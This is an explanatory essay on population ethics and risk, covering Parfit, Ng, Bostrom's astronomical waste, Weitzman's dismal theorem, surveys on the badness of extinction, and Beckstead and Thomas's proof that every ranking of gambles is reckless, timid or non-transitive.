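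Separability matters outside gambles too. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) describe it as crucial to weighing humanity's long-term survival against the welfare of people alive now, since only theories that add up lives must treat the loss of a vast future population as a correspondingly vast loss.

The threshold has a further problem. With ten billion people at a wellbeing of 100 and no past, V is 500 billion. Adding ten billion people at a wellbeing of 40 would lower V to about 467 billion, while adding a billion people at −10, whose lives are worse than nothing, would lower it only to about 471 billion. By this measure, it is better to add the bad lives than the good ones. This is the *sadistic conclusion*, and Bossert and colleagues prove that it follows for a broad class of theories that avoid the repugnant conclusion. Their proof also requires that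 inequalities within a group become negligible as the population around it grows.

### Replies to the Egypt objection

Hurka accepts that adding a happy person with a below-average life can make the world worse. Sider thinks Hudson's argument refutes Hurka's theory but not the idea of a falling weight. His alternative, *geometrism*, ranks the people whose lives are worth living from best off to worst off, and divides each person's wellbeing by a higher power of some number r, slightly above 1:

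u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …

Geometrism adds the bad lives in the same way, starting with the worst. For people who are equally well off, this sum has an upper limit, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow. But an extra person with a good life always increases the sum, whatever the Egyptians' lives were like. The theorem of Bossert and colleagues does not apply to Geometrism because the best-off few keep their full weight however many people join them.

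Geometrism also handles the gamble better. If we choose r so that weights halve with every ten billion people, the acceptable risk is 50%. Adding 100 billion equally happy people in the past divides the value of every later good life by the same factor, 1,024, so the acceptable risk does not change.

Sider does not endorse the theory, however, because it gives the best-off person the greatest weight, so a small gain for them can count for more than a larger gain for someone badly off. He also admits that a variant of the Egypt objection survives. If someone creates two hermits, say one happy and one miserable, whether this was good still depends on the Egyptians' welfare, which affects how much each hermit counts relative to the other.

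One could also reply that we need not insist on perfect separability. Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations might be acceptable, but object to dramatic ones. They argue that greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could not plausibly be trivial just because many great things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. The jump from 49.5% to 90.8% is not modest either, although it would be smaller with a higher M.

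Parfit's limit applies to each period of history separately, so on his version the Egyptians do not affect the calculation. People on distant planets still do if they live at the same time as us, so it matters a great deal when people live. On the Limited Quantity View, a trillion people who all live in one century are worth no more than ten billion. If the same trillion people live ten billion at a time over a hundred centuries, they are worth a hundred times as much as ten billion people who live for one century and have no successors. The acceptable risk for a trillion equally good lives is therefore zero if they are all lived in one century and 99% if they are spread over a hundred.

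### Lives of suffering

If the weight of a life falls as the population grows, then misery also counts for less when more people suffer it. With M at ten billion, an extra miserable life in a world of a trillion equally miserable people adds about a ten-thousandth as much badness as the first did. Parfit thinks a limit on the badness of suffering is much more implausible than the repugnant conclusion. He argues that another person's agony is just as bad however many others are already in agony.

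The obvious repair is to limit the value of good lives and count suffering in full. Parfit shows that this has bizarre results in large populations. Suppose that one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes their life worse than nothing, with a wellbeing of −100, while everyone else has a wellbeing of 100. With M at ten billion, the good lives can never be worth more than a trillion units. The bad lives have no such limit, so they outweigh the good ones once the population passes about 10²⁰. Above that size, this view implies that it would have been better if nobody had existed, although nearly everyone has an excellent life. If someone risked extinction for a chance at such a world, even winning the gamble would be worse than extinction.

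If the limit applies to each period separately, the problem disappears when the same people are spread over different periods. Each century of ten billion people adds 500 billion units of value from good lives and only 100 units of badness. The same lives could therefore be very good if spread over many centuries and very bad if they all occurred in one, which Parfit calls the *Absurd Conclusion*.

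He thinks the badness of suffering cannot have a limit, and infers that the value of good lives cannot have one either. *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view* (2001), by the philosopher Tim Mulgan, disputes this argument but still rejects the limited quantity view for other, more general reasons.

### Avoiding the repugnant conclusion without a ceiling

Parfit then looks for theories that keep the value of good lives unlimited and still rank A above Z. One is the *Valueless Level*, on which lives below a certain quality add nothing to the value of the world, even if they are worth living. Another is the *Lexical View*, on which every life worth living adds value, but no number of mediocre lives could be as good as a single blissful one.

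Neither offers a reason to be satisfied with ten billion excellent lives. On the first, a life of very high quality counts in full, so the acceptable risk for a trillion such lives is again 99%. *Critical-level utilitarianism*, which Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson introduced in 1984, gives the same result. It subtracts a fixed amount from each person's wellbeing before adding up the results, so it is also linear in the number of equally good lives.

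Parfit was not satisfied with either theory. Suppose a future contains ten billion people with lives just below the Valueless Level for every person whose life is worse than nothing. With enough people, this future would be worse than no future at all. If we lower the level to avoid this, we move back towards the repugnant conclusion, because a large enough population just above the level would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. The Lexical View has similar problems. Parfit therefore left his search for an acceptable theory, which he called Theory X, unfinished.

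Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, argued that no such theory exists. He used two principles that most people find hard to reject. The first, *Mere Addition*, is that adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make the world worse. Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, states the second, *Non-Antiegalitarianism*: of two populations of the same size, one with both a higher average and more equality is better. Together they lead from A to Z:

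1. Start with ten billion people at a wellbeing of 100.
2. Add 9,990 billion people at 0.1. By Mere Addition, the world is no worse. The average is now just under 0.2.
3. Replace this population with one of the same size in which everyone is at exactly 0.2. The average is higher and there is perfect equality, so by Non-Antiegalitarianism the world is better.

If the ranking is complete and transitive, a world of ten trillion people with lives barely worth living is better than the original world of ten billion. Number-dampened utilitarianism blocks the argument at step 2, because on that theory adding people with poor lives can make the world worse.

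Although Ng developed the number-dampened theory, he did not recommend it for judging which world is better. He found the argument for the repugnant conclusion compelling, and held that we should use the total view for impartial comparisons. Others have since defended the same conclusion. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues that opposition to it rests on a bare appeal to intuition. Ng kept the dampened theory for choices that affect our own interests, where we may decide to be partial and trade the good of future people against our own. On his view, a planner who accepts at most a 49.5% risk for a trillion lives may be making a permissible choice, but cannot defend it by saying that the trillion lives are worth less than a hundred times as much as the ten billion.

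## 2003 to 2019: Very large futures and unlimited losses

Parfit and Ng tested theories against imaginary populations, but Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people an advanced civilisation could support and asked what a utilitarian should do about it. His argument relies on value that keeps rising as the future gets larger. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman studied catastrophes that leave people with almost nothing, using an argument that relies on value that keeps falling as people get poorer.

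### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. His higher estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. He assumes that one star's energy could power 10⁴² computing operations per second and that running a human mind takes 10¹⁷, which allows 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster.

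The stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so if a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster prevents 10²³ possible lives on the lower estimate and 10³⁸ on the higher one. The lower estimate amounts to a loss of more than ten trillion possible lives every second.

This loss is enormous only if an extra happy life counts in full however many others there are, and counts the same whenever it is lived. Bostrom thinks both conditions can be relaxed. If one part of what is good, such as diversity, levels off as population grows, but another significant part keeps adding up, the second part will dominate once the population is large enough. For example, if we add x/1000 to the bounded function x/(x + 0.25), the extra term hardly affects the value of the present world, but it adds a million units to the value of a world a billion times as large.

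### A percentage point of risk

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, although these figures might seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. He argues that a delay loses only the early part of a future that could last for billions of years, while extinction loses all of it. He claims that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

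We can check this figure. Let T be the length of the future in years, each equally valuable, and let p be the probability that humanity survives to enjoy it. A delay of d years that raises p by one percentage point is worthwhile if

(p + 0.01) × (T − d) ≥ p × T

so the longest worthwhile delay is 0.01 × T/(p + 0.01). If T is a billion years and the delay raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, this comes to exactly 10 million years. If the chance rises from 50% to 51%, it comes to 19.6 million. A longer future would justify a proportionally longer delay, so Bostrom's figure is a fair lower bound on his assumptions. The number of people per star makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides equally.

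Bostrom says that his conclusion could survive some discounting of future goods. But if each year counts for 1% less than the year before, even an endless future is worth only about a hundred undiscounted years, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about one year.

Someone with satiable values could be even more patient than Bostrom's utilitarian. Suppose the future would be a billion times the size of the present world, and a delay would remove the last percentage point of extinction risk but waste most of this future. On the function x/(x + 0.25), the delay is worthwhile as long as it leaves a world at least about 25 times the present size, which already has 99% of the maximum value.

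Linear and satiable values differ much more over how extinction risk compares with other problems. On the linear function, reducing the risk of losing this future by one in a billion is worth as much as the whole present world. On the bounded function, reducing it by a percentage point is worth at most 0.01, or 1.25% of the value of the present world. Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four" therefore depends on linear values, or something close to them.

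Bostrom's conclusion is less clear-cut for people who care mainly about those who already exist. For them, extinction would cost each of the six billion people then alive about 40 years of life. He treats this loss as comparable to the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease, unless some of those people could live long enough to benefit from settling space. Extra material resources do little for an individual whose basic needs are met, but Bostrom sees no clear reason why the value of much longer lives and greater mental powers must level off similarly. If it does not, people who care mainly about those already alive have a reason to want technology before they die of old age, which they must weigh against the danger of extinction. Bostrom develops this comparison in a later paper on existing people.

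According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, many writers now use the term to mean the loss of the future through extinction, rather than in its original sense of the value lost through delay.

### What happens if we wait

The linear planner in the first section would accept almost any risk of extinction for a large enough prize, while Bostrom's utilitarian, who has the same values, would wait millions of years to avoid a small risk. They choose differently because a planner who declines the basic gamble keeps only the present world, whereas Bostrom assumes that a civilisation that waits can still settle the supercluster later.

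The following calculation is an illustration and is not Bostrom's own. Suppose that waiting gives humanity a probability q of reaching the same large future safely, and otherwise leaves the present world as it is. We can ignore the cost of the delay itself, since a century is only a ten-millionth of a billion years. The gamble is then at least as good as waiting if

(1 − r) × v(k) ≥ q × v(k) + (1 − q) × v(1)

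which gives

acceptable risk = (1 − q) × [1 − v(1)/v(k)]

This is the earlier formula multiplied by 1 − q, the probability that waiting fails to produce the large future. The table applies it to a millionfold prize.

| Chance that waiting leads to the large future | Linear: x | Logarithmic: 6 + ln x | Bounded: x/(x + 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 100% | 69.7% | 20% |
| 50% | about 50% | 34.9% | 10% |
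| 95% | about 5% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 99% | about 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

If they agree about q, someone with linear values will always accept about five times as much risk as someone with this bounded function. But the person with satiable values can accept more risk if they disagree about q. For example, a person with satiable values who thinks waiting has no chance of success will accept a 10% risk of extinction, while a person with linear values who gives waiting a 95% chance of success will refuse it.

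Waiting may also carry its own risk of extinction. If this risk is s, then

acceptable risk = (1 − q) − (1 − q − s) × v(1)/v(k)

With q at 95% and s at 3%, the highest acceptable risk is 3.4% instead of 1% under the bounded function, and still about 5% under the linear function. The linear figure hardly changes because, next to the enormous prize, staying at the present size forever is almost as bad as extinction. Bostrom's definition of existential risk similarly includes any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Under the bounded function, staying at the present size forever still has 80% of the maximum value, so it is a much smaller loss than extinction.

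If s is 5%, waiting leads either to the large future or to extinction, just as the gamble does. The acceptable risk is then 5% under every value function that ranks the large future above extinction, because the two options differ only in their chance of success. The shape of the value function therefore matters only to the extent that humanity could survive without reaching the large future.

### The dismal theorem

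Bostrom's argument treats extinction as a loss of fixed size. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the danger lies in our inability to say how bad a catastrophe might be. He pooled 22 studies cited in 2007 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Together they implied about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. After allowing for the greenhouse gases that thawing soils would release, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He stressed that these estimates were extremely crude and that his argument did not need precise ones.

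It depends instead on how quickly probability declines as outcomes get more extreme. A distribution has a *thin tail* if the probability falls at least exponentially, as in a normal distribution (the bell curve), and a *fat tail* if it falls more slowly.

Weitzman argues that limited evidence tends to produce fat tails. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, but we don't know how wide the curve is. We can estimate its width from past data, but no finite amount of data will rule out a very wide curve, so we have to average over many possible widths. The average has a fat tail even though each curve has a thin one, and more data makes that tail less fat but never thin.

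A fat tail is a serious problem if utility falls without limit as people get poorer. With CRRA utility and γ at 2, utility is a constant minus 1/c, so the loss roughly doubles each time consumption, c, halves. Suppose the probability of n halvings is 1/n⁶ for every n from 2 upwards. These probabilities add up to only 1.7%.

| Halvings | Consumption left | Probability | Loss of utility | Probability × loss |
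|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32 | 1 in 15,625 | 31 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 in a million | 1,023 | 0.001 |
| 20 | about a millionth | 1 in 64 million | about a million | 0.016 |
| 40 | about a trillionth | 1 in 4.1 billion | about 1.1 trillion | 268 |

The last column falls at first, then rises without limit, so the expected loss is infinite. This is a St Petersburg game with losses in place of prizes. If the tail were thin, with the probability of n halvings falling in proportion to 2^(−n²), the products would shrink to zero and their sum would be finite.

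Weitzman's *dismal theorem* concerns a closely related quantity, the amount that people today should be willing to give up for a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption. An extra unit is worth more to someone who has less, so this amount depends heavily on the worst outcomes. Weitzman proves that it grows without limit as we relax whatever assumption keeps consumption above a minimum level. This holds for every γ above zero, including values below 1, for which utility itself has a minimum. In his model, expected utility becomes infinitely negative only if γ is above 1.

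Curves with γ above 1 also have a ceiling, so a planner can have satiable values, refuse every large gamble for a richer world, and still let a tiny chance of destitution determine every decision. Weitzman asks how we should compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. If every option has an infinite expected loss, expected utility cannot rank them, and the planner may be unable to decide.

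### The value of a statistical life

Weitzman makes the loss finite by assuming that people die if their consumption falls below a certain level, and that death is a finite loss. To estimate the size of that loss, he uses the *value of a statistical life*, the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year in return for 1% of a year's consumption. On average, one extra person will die, and the group will receive a total of 100 times one person's annual consumption, which is their value of a statistical life. Weitzman takes 100 times consumption per person as a rough figure from the empirical literature. Jones uses similar estimates to decide how much better life is than death in his model of AI.

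Call this multiple λ (lambda). If γ is 2, death has a utility of zero and present consumption is 1, utility is 1 + λ − 1/c. Present life then has a utility of λ, and the level at which people die is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1% of present consumption if λ is 100. To remove a probability q of catastrophe, it is worth giving up at most a fraction w of consumption, where

w = qλ/(1 + qλ)

Weitzman thinks that λ should be much higher for civilisation as a whole than for one person, but he does not claim to know how much higher. For a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life, the answer varies widely with λ:

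| Value of what is lost, as a multiple of consumption | Consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The 83% is Weitzman's own example. The price is now finite, but it depends on how much people would pay to keep civilisation from ending. Nobody can measure that well, because we cannot observe it as we can observe the wages workers accept for dangerous jobs.

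The same number also limits how much risk is acceptable for a very large gain. Utility in this formula cannot exceed 1 + λ, so even for unlimited consumption the acceptable risk is at most 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 6, Jones's figure for a year of life relative to a year's consumption, the cap is the 14.3% in the first section. The life and the consumption being compared must cover the same period, however, and the figure of 100 compares a whole remaining life to a single year's consumption. If someone has 40 years left and the prize lasts for the rest of their life, the right multiple is 100/40, or 2.5, and the cap is 29%.

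### Replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus (2010) explains that an infinite expected loss requires both a fat tail and unlimited exposure. If possible losses are limited, or the tail is thin enough, the ordinary calculation gives a finite answer.

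Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects to CRRA utility. He notes that, combined with fat tails, it implies society should be willing to sacrifice close to 100% of its output to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. He argues that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit as people get poorer. If we cap that value, its expectation is finite even if the tail is fat.

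He adds that a thin tail can then justify more spending than a fat one. For example, if γ is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c². Without a cap, a 1% chance that consumption falls to a thousandth of its present level adds 10,000 to the expected value of an extra unit, while a 5% chance that it falls to a fifth adds 1.25. If an extra unit can never be worth more than 100, the first risk adds only 1, while the second still adds 1.25.

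Weitzman had anticipated this sort of reply. He agreed that the infinity is easy to remove by limiting utility or cutting off the tail, but argued that the answer may then depend on where we put the limit, which is little more than a guess. He made a similar complaint about economic models of climate change, which estimated the damage from extreme warming by extrapolating from the damage at 2 or 3°C. They typically divided consumption by 1 + aT², where T is the warming and a is a constant. He thought it more reasonable to multiply consumption by e^(−aT²). If we set both formulas to leave 97.5% of consumption at 2.5°C, they still nearly agree at 10°C, where they leave 71% and 67%. At 20°C they leave 38% and 20%, and we cannot determine which is right from data on mild warming.

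How much the limit matters depends on how likely we are to reach it. With the probabilities in the table of halvings, the loss is infinite only because of outcomes nobody could survive. If people die at 1% of present consumption, the expected loss is 0.065, and if they can survive down to 0.1%, it is only 0.069, so Pindyck's cap solves the problem and its exact level is unimportant. But if there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life, multiplying λ by ten also multiplies the expected loss by ten. The infinity is therefore a distraction from the harder problem of estimating the probability of total disaster. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to their particular form.

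### Do people find extinction uniquely bad?

Bostrom and Weitzman both needed a figure for how bad extinction is compared to other outcomes. One might try to get it by asking people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people about a thought experiment from Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the last 1% of deaths made the greater difference, because they would also end humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree.

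The researchers replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and the 99% with 80%, to make recovery more plausible. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then asked those who ranked extinction worst whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who chooses the second and third finds extinction *uniquely bad* in the researchers' sense.

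The researchers ran the main experiment on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. The first version gave only the outcomes. In the second, the catastrophe killed zebras, and in the third, it made people sterile rather than killing them. The fourth reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. The fifth told them that any survivors would recover and live for a very long time in a world better than today's "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The researchers also gave the first and fifth versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked it last.

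| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare outcomes | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction, but a description of a very good future reversed the majority in all three groups that had not already agreed with him. The reminder alone more than doubled the share who agreed with him in both countries, although it didn't describe how good the future would be. The authors infer that people who see only the outcomes tend to focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes later. The results for zebras and sterilisation support this, since both versions make the immediate harm to people less vivid. In the American sample, however,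 the effect of sterilisation narrowly missed statistical significance.

### What the answers reveal about value

Because the survey compares outcomes directly, without probabilities, attitudes to risk do not distort the answers. But we can't infer from an answer whether someone's values are linear or satiable unless we know which outcomes the person had in mind. Suppose two people think only about those alive today and judge each outcome by the fraction who survive, x. If value is linear in x, killing 80% of people loses 0.8 units of value and killing the rest loses another 0.2, so extinction is not uniquely bad. If value follows the bounded function x/(x + 0.25), the first 80% of deaths lower it from 0.8 to 0.44 and the rest lower it by a further 0.44, so extinction is uniquely bad. If the two people instead think about a long future after recovery, both will find extinction uniquely bad.

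In the description of a very good future, life is also both longer and better, and the survey did not vary how many people would live in that future. To test whether people's values level off, researchers would have to offer good futures of several very different sizes and see whether judgements stop changing as the size grows.

In the 2019 study, a separate sample of 183 Americans rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. This question bears more directly on whether value is linear in the number of lives. The average answer was 4.45, slightly above the midpoint. On the total view, the world clearly does get better, so many of these participants do not seem to hold that view, although 78% of them thought human extinction would be bad.

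People may not use a stable value function to answer such questions. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. In another experiment, having participants first consider a risk to a city of a million people lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how they ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other social problems. In a third experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value reasoning changed neither the threshold nor the ranking. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues offer several explanations, including that people already reason roughly in this way and that their priorities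 are relatively fixed.

Surveys can also show that people hold a view without showing that it is correct. Schubert and his co-authors warn against treating answers to the bare question as considered opinions, and note that participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is some evidence that careful thought favours Parfit's answer, but it is far from an argument for it. Someone could reflect carefully, agree that losing the whole future would be far worse than losing 80% of the people alive today, and still think that a future of ten billion people is almost as good as one of a trillion.

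## 2013 to 2024: Proofs that every view has a cost

Surveys cannot settle whether value levels off, but we can work out what each answer implies. Nick Beckstead described a puzzle about this in his 2013 doctoral dissertation and later developed it with Teruji Thomas. They prove that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. Linear value functions have one, and bounded functions have another.

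### The devil's tickets

In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its value.

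| Swaps | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like a clear improvement. But after 50,000 of them, the person has given up a certain year for a ticket that will almost certainly be worthless, and dies that night. We can respond in three ways:

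- *Recklessness*: however good a sure payoff is, and however small a probability, there is some finite payoff so large that this small chance of it is better.
- *Timidity*: at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for even a slight loss of probability.
- *Non-transitivity*: one gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, although the first is not better than the third.

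There is no fourth response. If a theory is not timid, there is some small cut in probability, say 0.1%, that a large enough increase in the payoff always outweighs. About 27,600 such cuts take the probability from 1 to one in a trillion. If each step is an improvement and the ranking is transitive, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast payoff is better than the original payoff for certain. The same reasoning works for any other probability above zero, so the theory is reckless.

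Beckstead and Thomas do not examine non-transitivity in depth. They are not inclined to accept it, but they think their argument gives some reason to take it more seriously. The drawback is that someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, has no favourite among them.

### Who stops trading

With a linear value function, each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so the person accepts all 50,000. Now suppose the value of x years is x/(x + 100), so a century has half the maximum value. The person now stops after five swaps, with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. If the ticket works, those years already give them 99.9001% of the maximum value, so they would refuse to lose another thousandth of the probability even for unlimited years.

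With the logarithmic function 6 + ln x, the person accepts 997 swaps and stops with a 37% chance of 10⁹⁹⁷ years. This function is also reckless, even though stopping looks timid, because the devil can always secure another swap by offering more years. Slightly more than ten times as many years is enough for the next swap, and about ten billion times as many is enough even when the ticket is for 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years. Beckstead and Thomas show more generally that, if we rank gambles by expected value, recklessness is equivalent to having no ceiling on value and timidity to having one.

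### The price of timidity

The person who stops after five swaps may seem sensible, since a life of a million years might become boring. Stopping is harder to defend when the gamble is about saving lives. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of activating a device that saves 1,000 people. An engineer redesigns the device to save 10,000, but with a 1% chance of a fault, in which case it saves only 999. The next redesign saves 100,000, or 998 if there is a fault. Each further redesign multiplies the number saved by ten, but saves one fewer person if there is a fault.

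After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks every change is an improvement must prefer this raffle to the original. A timid theory blocks some arguments of this kind, but only by rejecting one of the changes. If the value function is x/(x + 1 billion), for example, the 18th change makes things worse. One life in an event with a probability of one in a thousand then matters more than any number of extra lives in an event that is 99 times as probable.

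Timidity can also require extreme caution when no small probabilities are involved. Suppose a fair coin decides between a very long happy life and a short period of misery:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If ten billion years are already close enough to the ceiling, A is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years. This result is hard to accept, and unlike in the case of the devil's last ticket, we cannot blame the difficulty on our poor grasp of tiny probabilities.

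A third cost comes from people whom we cannot affect. Population ethicists had already objected that variable-value theories make our choices depend on ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has a striking version of this problem, at least for goods that could also exist far away. We can illustrate it with the function x/(x + 10 billion). Suppose there is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy contains 10²³ happy people, and otherwise it is empty. We can choose between two projects here:

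1. The first creates 10²³ happy people with a probability of one in two trillion.
2. The second creates 10³⁶ happy people with a probability of one half.

The second project creates far more people and is a trillion times as likely to succeed. Neither project affects the distant galaxy. But if the first succeeds only when that galaxy is empty, and the second only when it is full, the bounded function values the first about ten times as highly. When the galaxy is full, value is already so near its maximum that even 10³⁶ more people add only a ten-trillionth of that maximum.

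Timid theories still favor some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians say that the past was wonderful but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. With the function x/(x + 0.25), a small improvement is worth about 640,000 times as much in a world of size 1 as in a world of size 1,000. So if the world has size 1,000 according to the historians but might have size 1 if there was a conspiracy, a one-in-100,000 chance of a conspiracy can make the second policy better. People with satiable values who think the world is already excellent should therefore focus on the unlikely possibility that they are wrong.

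### The price of recklessness

The St Petersburg game causes trouble for expected value when value is unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar game causes trouble for every reckless theory, whether or not it ranks gambles by expected value. Recklessness implies that for any payoff x₀, there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that pays x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8 and so on is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x₂ alone, which is better than x₁ for certain. By the same reasoning, the gamble is better than x₂, x₃ and every other prize it could pay.

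This forces the reckless theorist to reject one of two principles. The first is that a gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case. The second is that a gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. By the second principle, the game above would be better than itself. Bounded value functions satisfy both principles.

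Recklessness has a further consequence if infinite payoffs are possible. Someone who would give up any sure finite good for a tiny chance of a large enough finite one would surely also give it up for the same chance of an infinite one. Blaise Pascal reasoned similarly in his wager, arguing that a chance of eternal happiness outweighs any worldly cost. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that must divide its resources between building a superb but finite utopia and searching for a way to create infinite value. The search is hopeless, and the citizens are almost sure of this, but as long as they are not completely sure, they keep spending almost everything on it.

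In practice, reckless planners might avoid this result because safeguarding humanity's future seems the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value. Beckstead and Thomas find the reasoning strange even then, since the main reason to prevent a disaster would be a remote chance of infinite value rather than the harm to the people it would kill. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* is less optimistic about the practical results. It argues that it would be suspiciously convenient if our actions' effects on the chance of infinite value always cancelled out, so a fanatic must constantly look for tiny differences between those effects.

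*Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue that Bostrom published in 2009, replaces the infinite reward with a finite one. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger asks how unlikely the promise is and then promises enough to make up for it. If Pascal's values are linear and he puts the probability at one in a quadrillion, he should accept any reward worth more than a quadrillion wallets. He can reply that larger promises are less credible, but this helps only if his trust falls at least as fast as the promises grow. If his values have a low enough ceiling, he can keep his wallet without estimating how quickly his trust should fall.

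### Lin's wasted trip

A *money pump* is a series of choices that each appeal to a person when they make them, but that together leave them certain to be worse off than if they had done nothing. Russell and Isaacs describe one for Lin, who values money linearly and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg game that pays $2, $4, $8 and so on. Someone with a ticket for a second St Petersburg game, played with a different coin, offers to swap tickets and give her $100. The taxi there and back costs $50. The two games have the same prizes and probabilities, so Lin expects to gain from the trip and sets off.

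When she arrives, she learns that the second game has just paid $16. The swap would now give her $116, but her ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and ends up $50 poorer.

Lin would have gone home whatever the second game had paid, so she could have predicted this before she left. She violates what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. It says that if one option is at least as good as another given every possible answer to some question, even a question with infinitely many possible answers, then it is at least as good before we learn the answer. Lin prefers her own ticket given every possible result of the second game, yet prefers to swap before she knows the result, so she would do better not to learn it.

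Savage's axiom P2 leads to the same principle for questions with finitely many possible answers. The usual reasons for accepting this finite principle are that it prevents sure losses and ensures that free information is never harmful. Russell and Isaacs argue that these reasons support the infinite principle equally well. Some philosophers reply that Lin chooses rationally each time, and that nobody is to blame if two rational choices combine badly. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would undermine the finite principle too.

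They are still not certain that Lin's preferences are irrational. Suppose that however small a chance Methuselah is offered of living longer, he would prefer it to a dollar if the extension were long enough. That seems perfectly reasonable, but it exposes him to the same losses as Lin unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar. Like Savage's theorem, the pump needs a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes, so it does not apply to an extinction gamble with only two outcomes.

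### A defence of fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts recklessness, which it calls *fanaticism*. In its main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund speculative research into a form of computing that might allow life to survive indefinitely. Funding the research has a tiny chance of making the difference between failure and a vast number of blissful lives. Fanaticism implies that funding the research is better if the number of lives is large enough.

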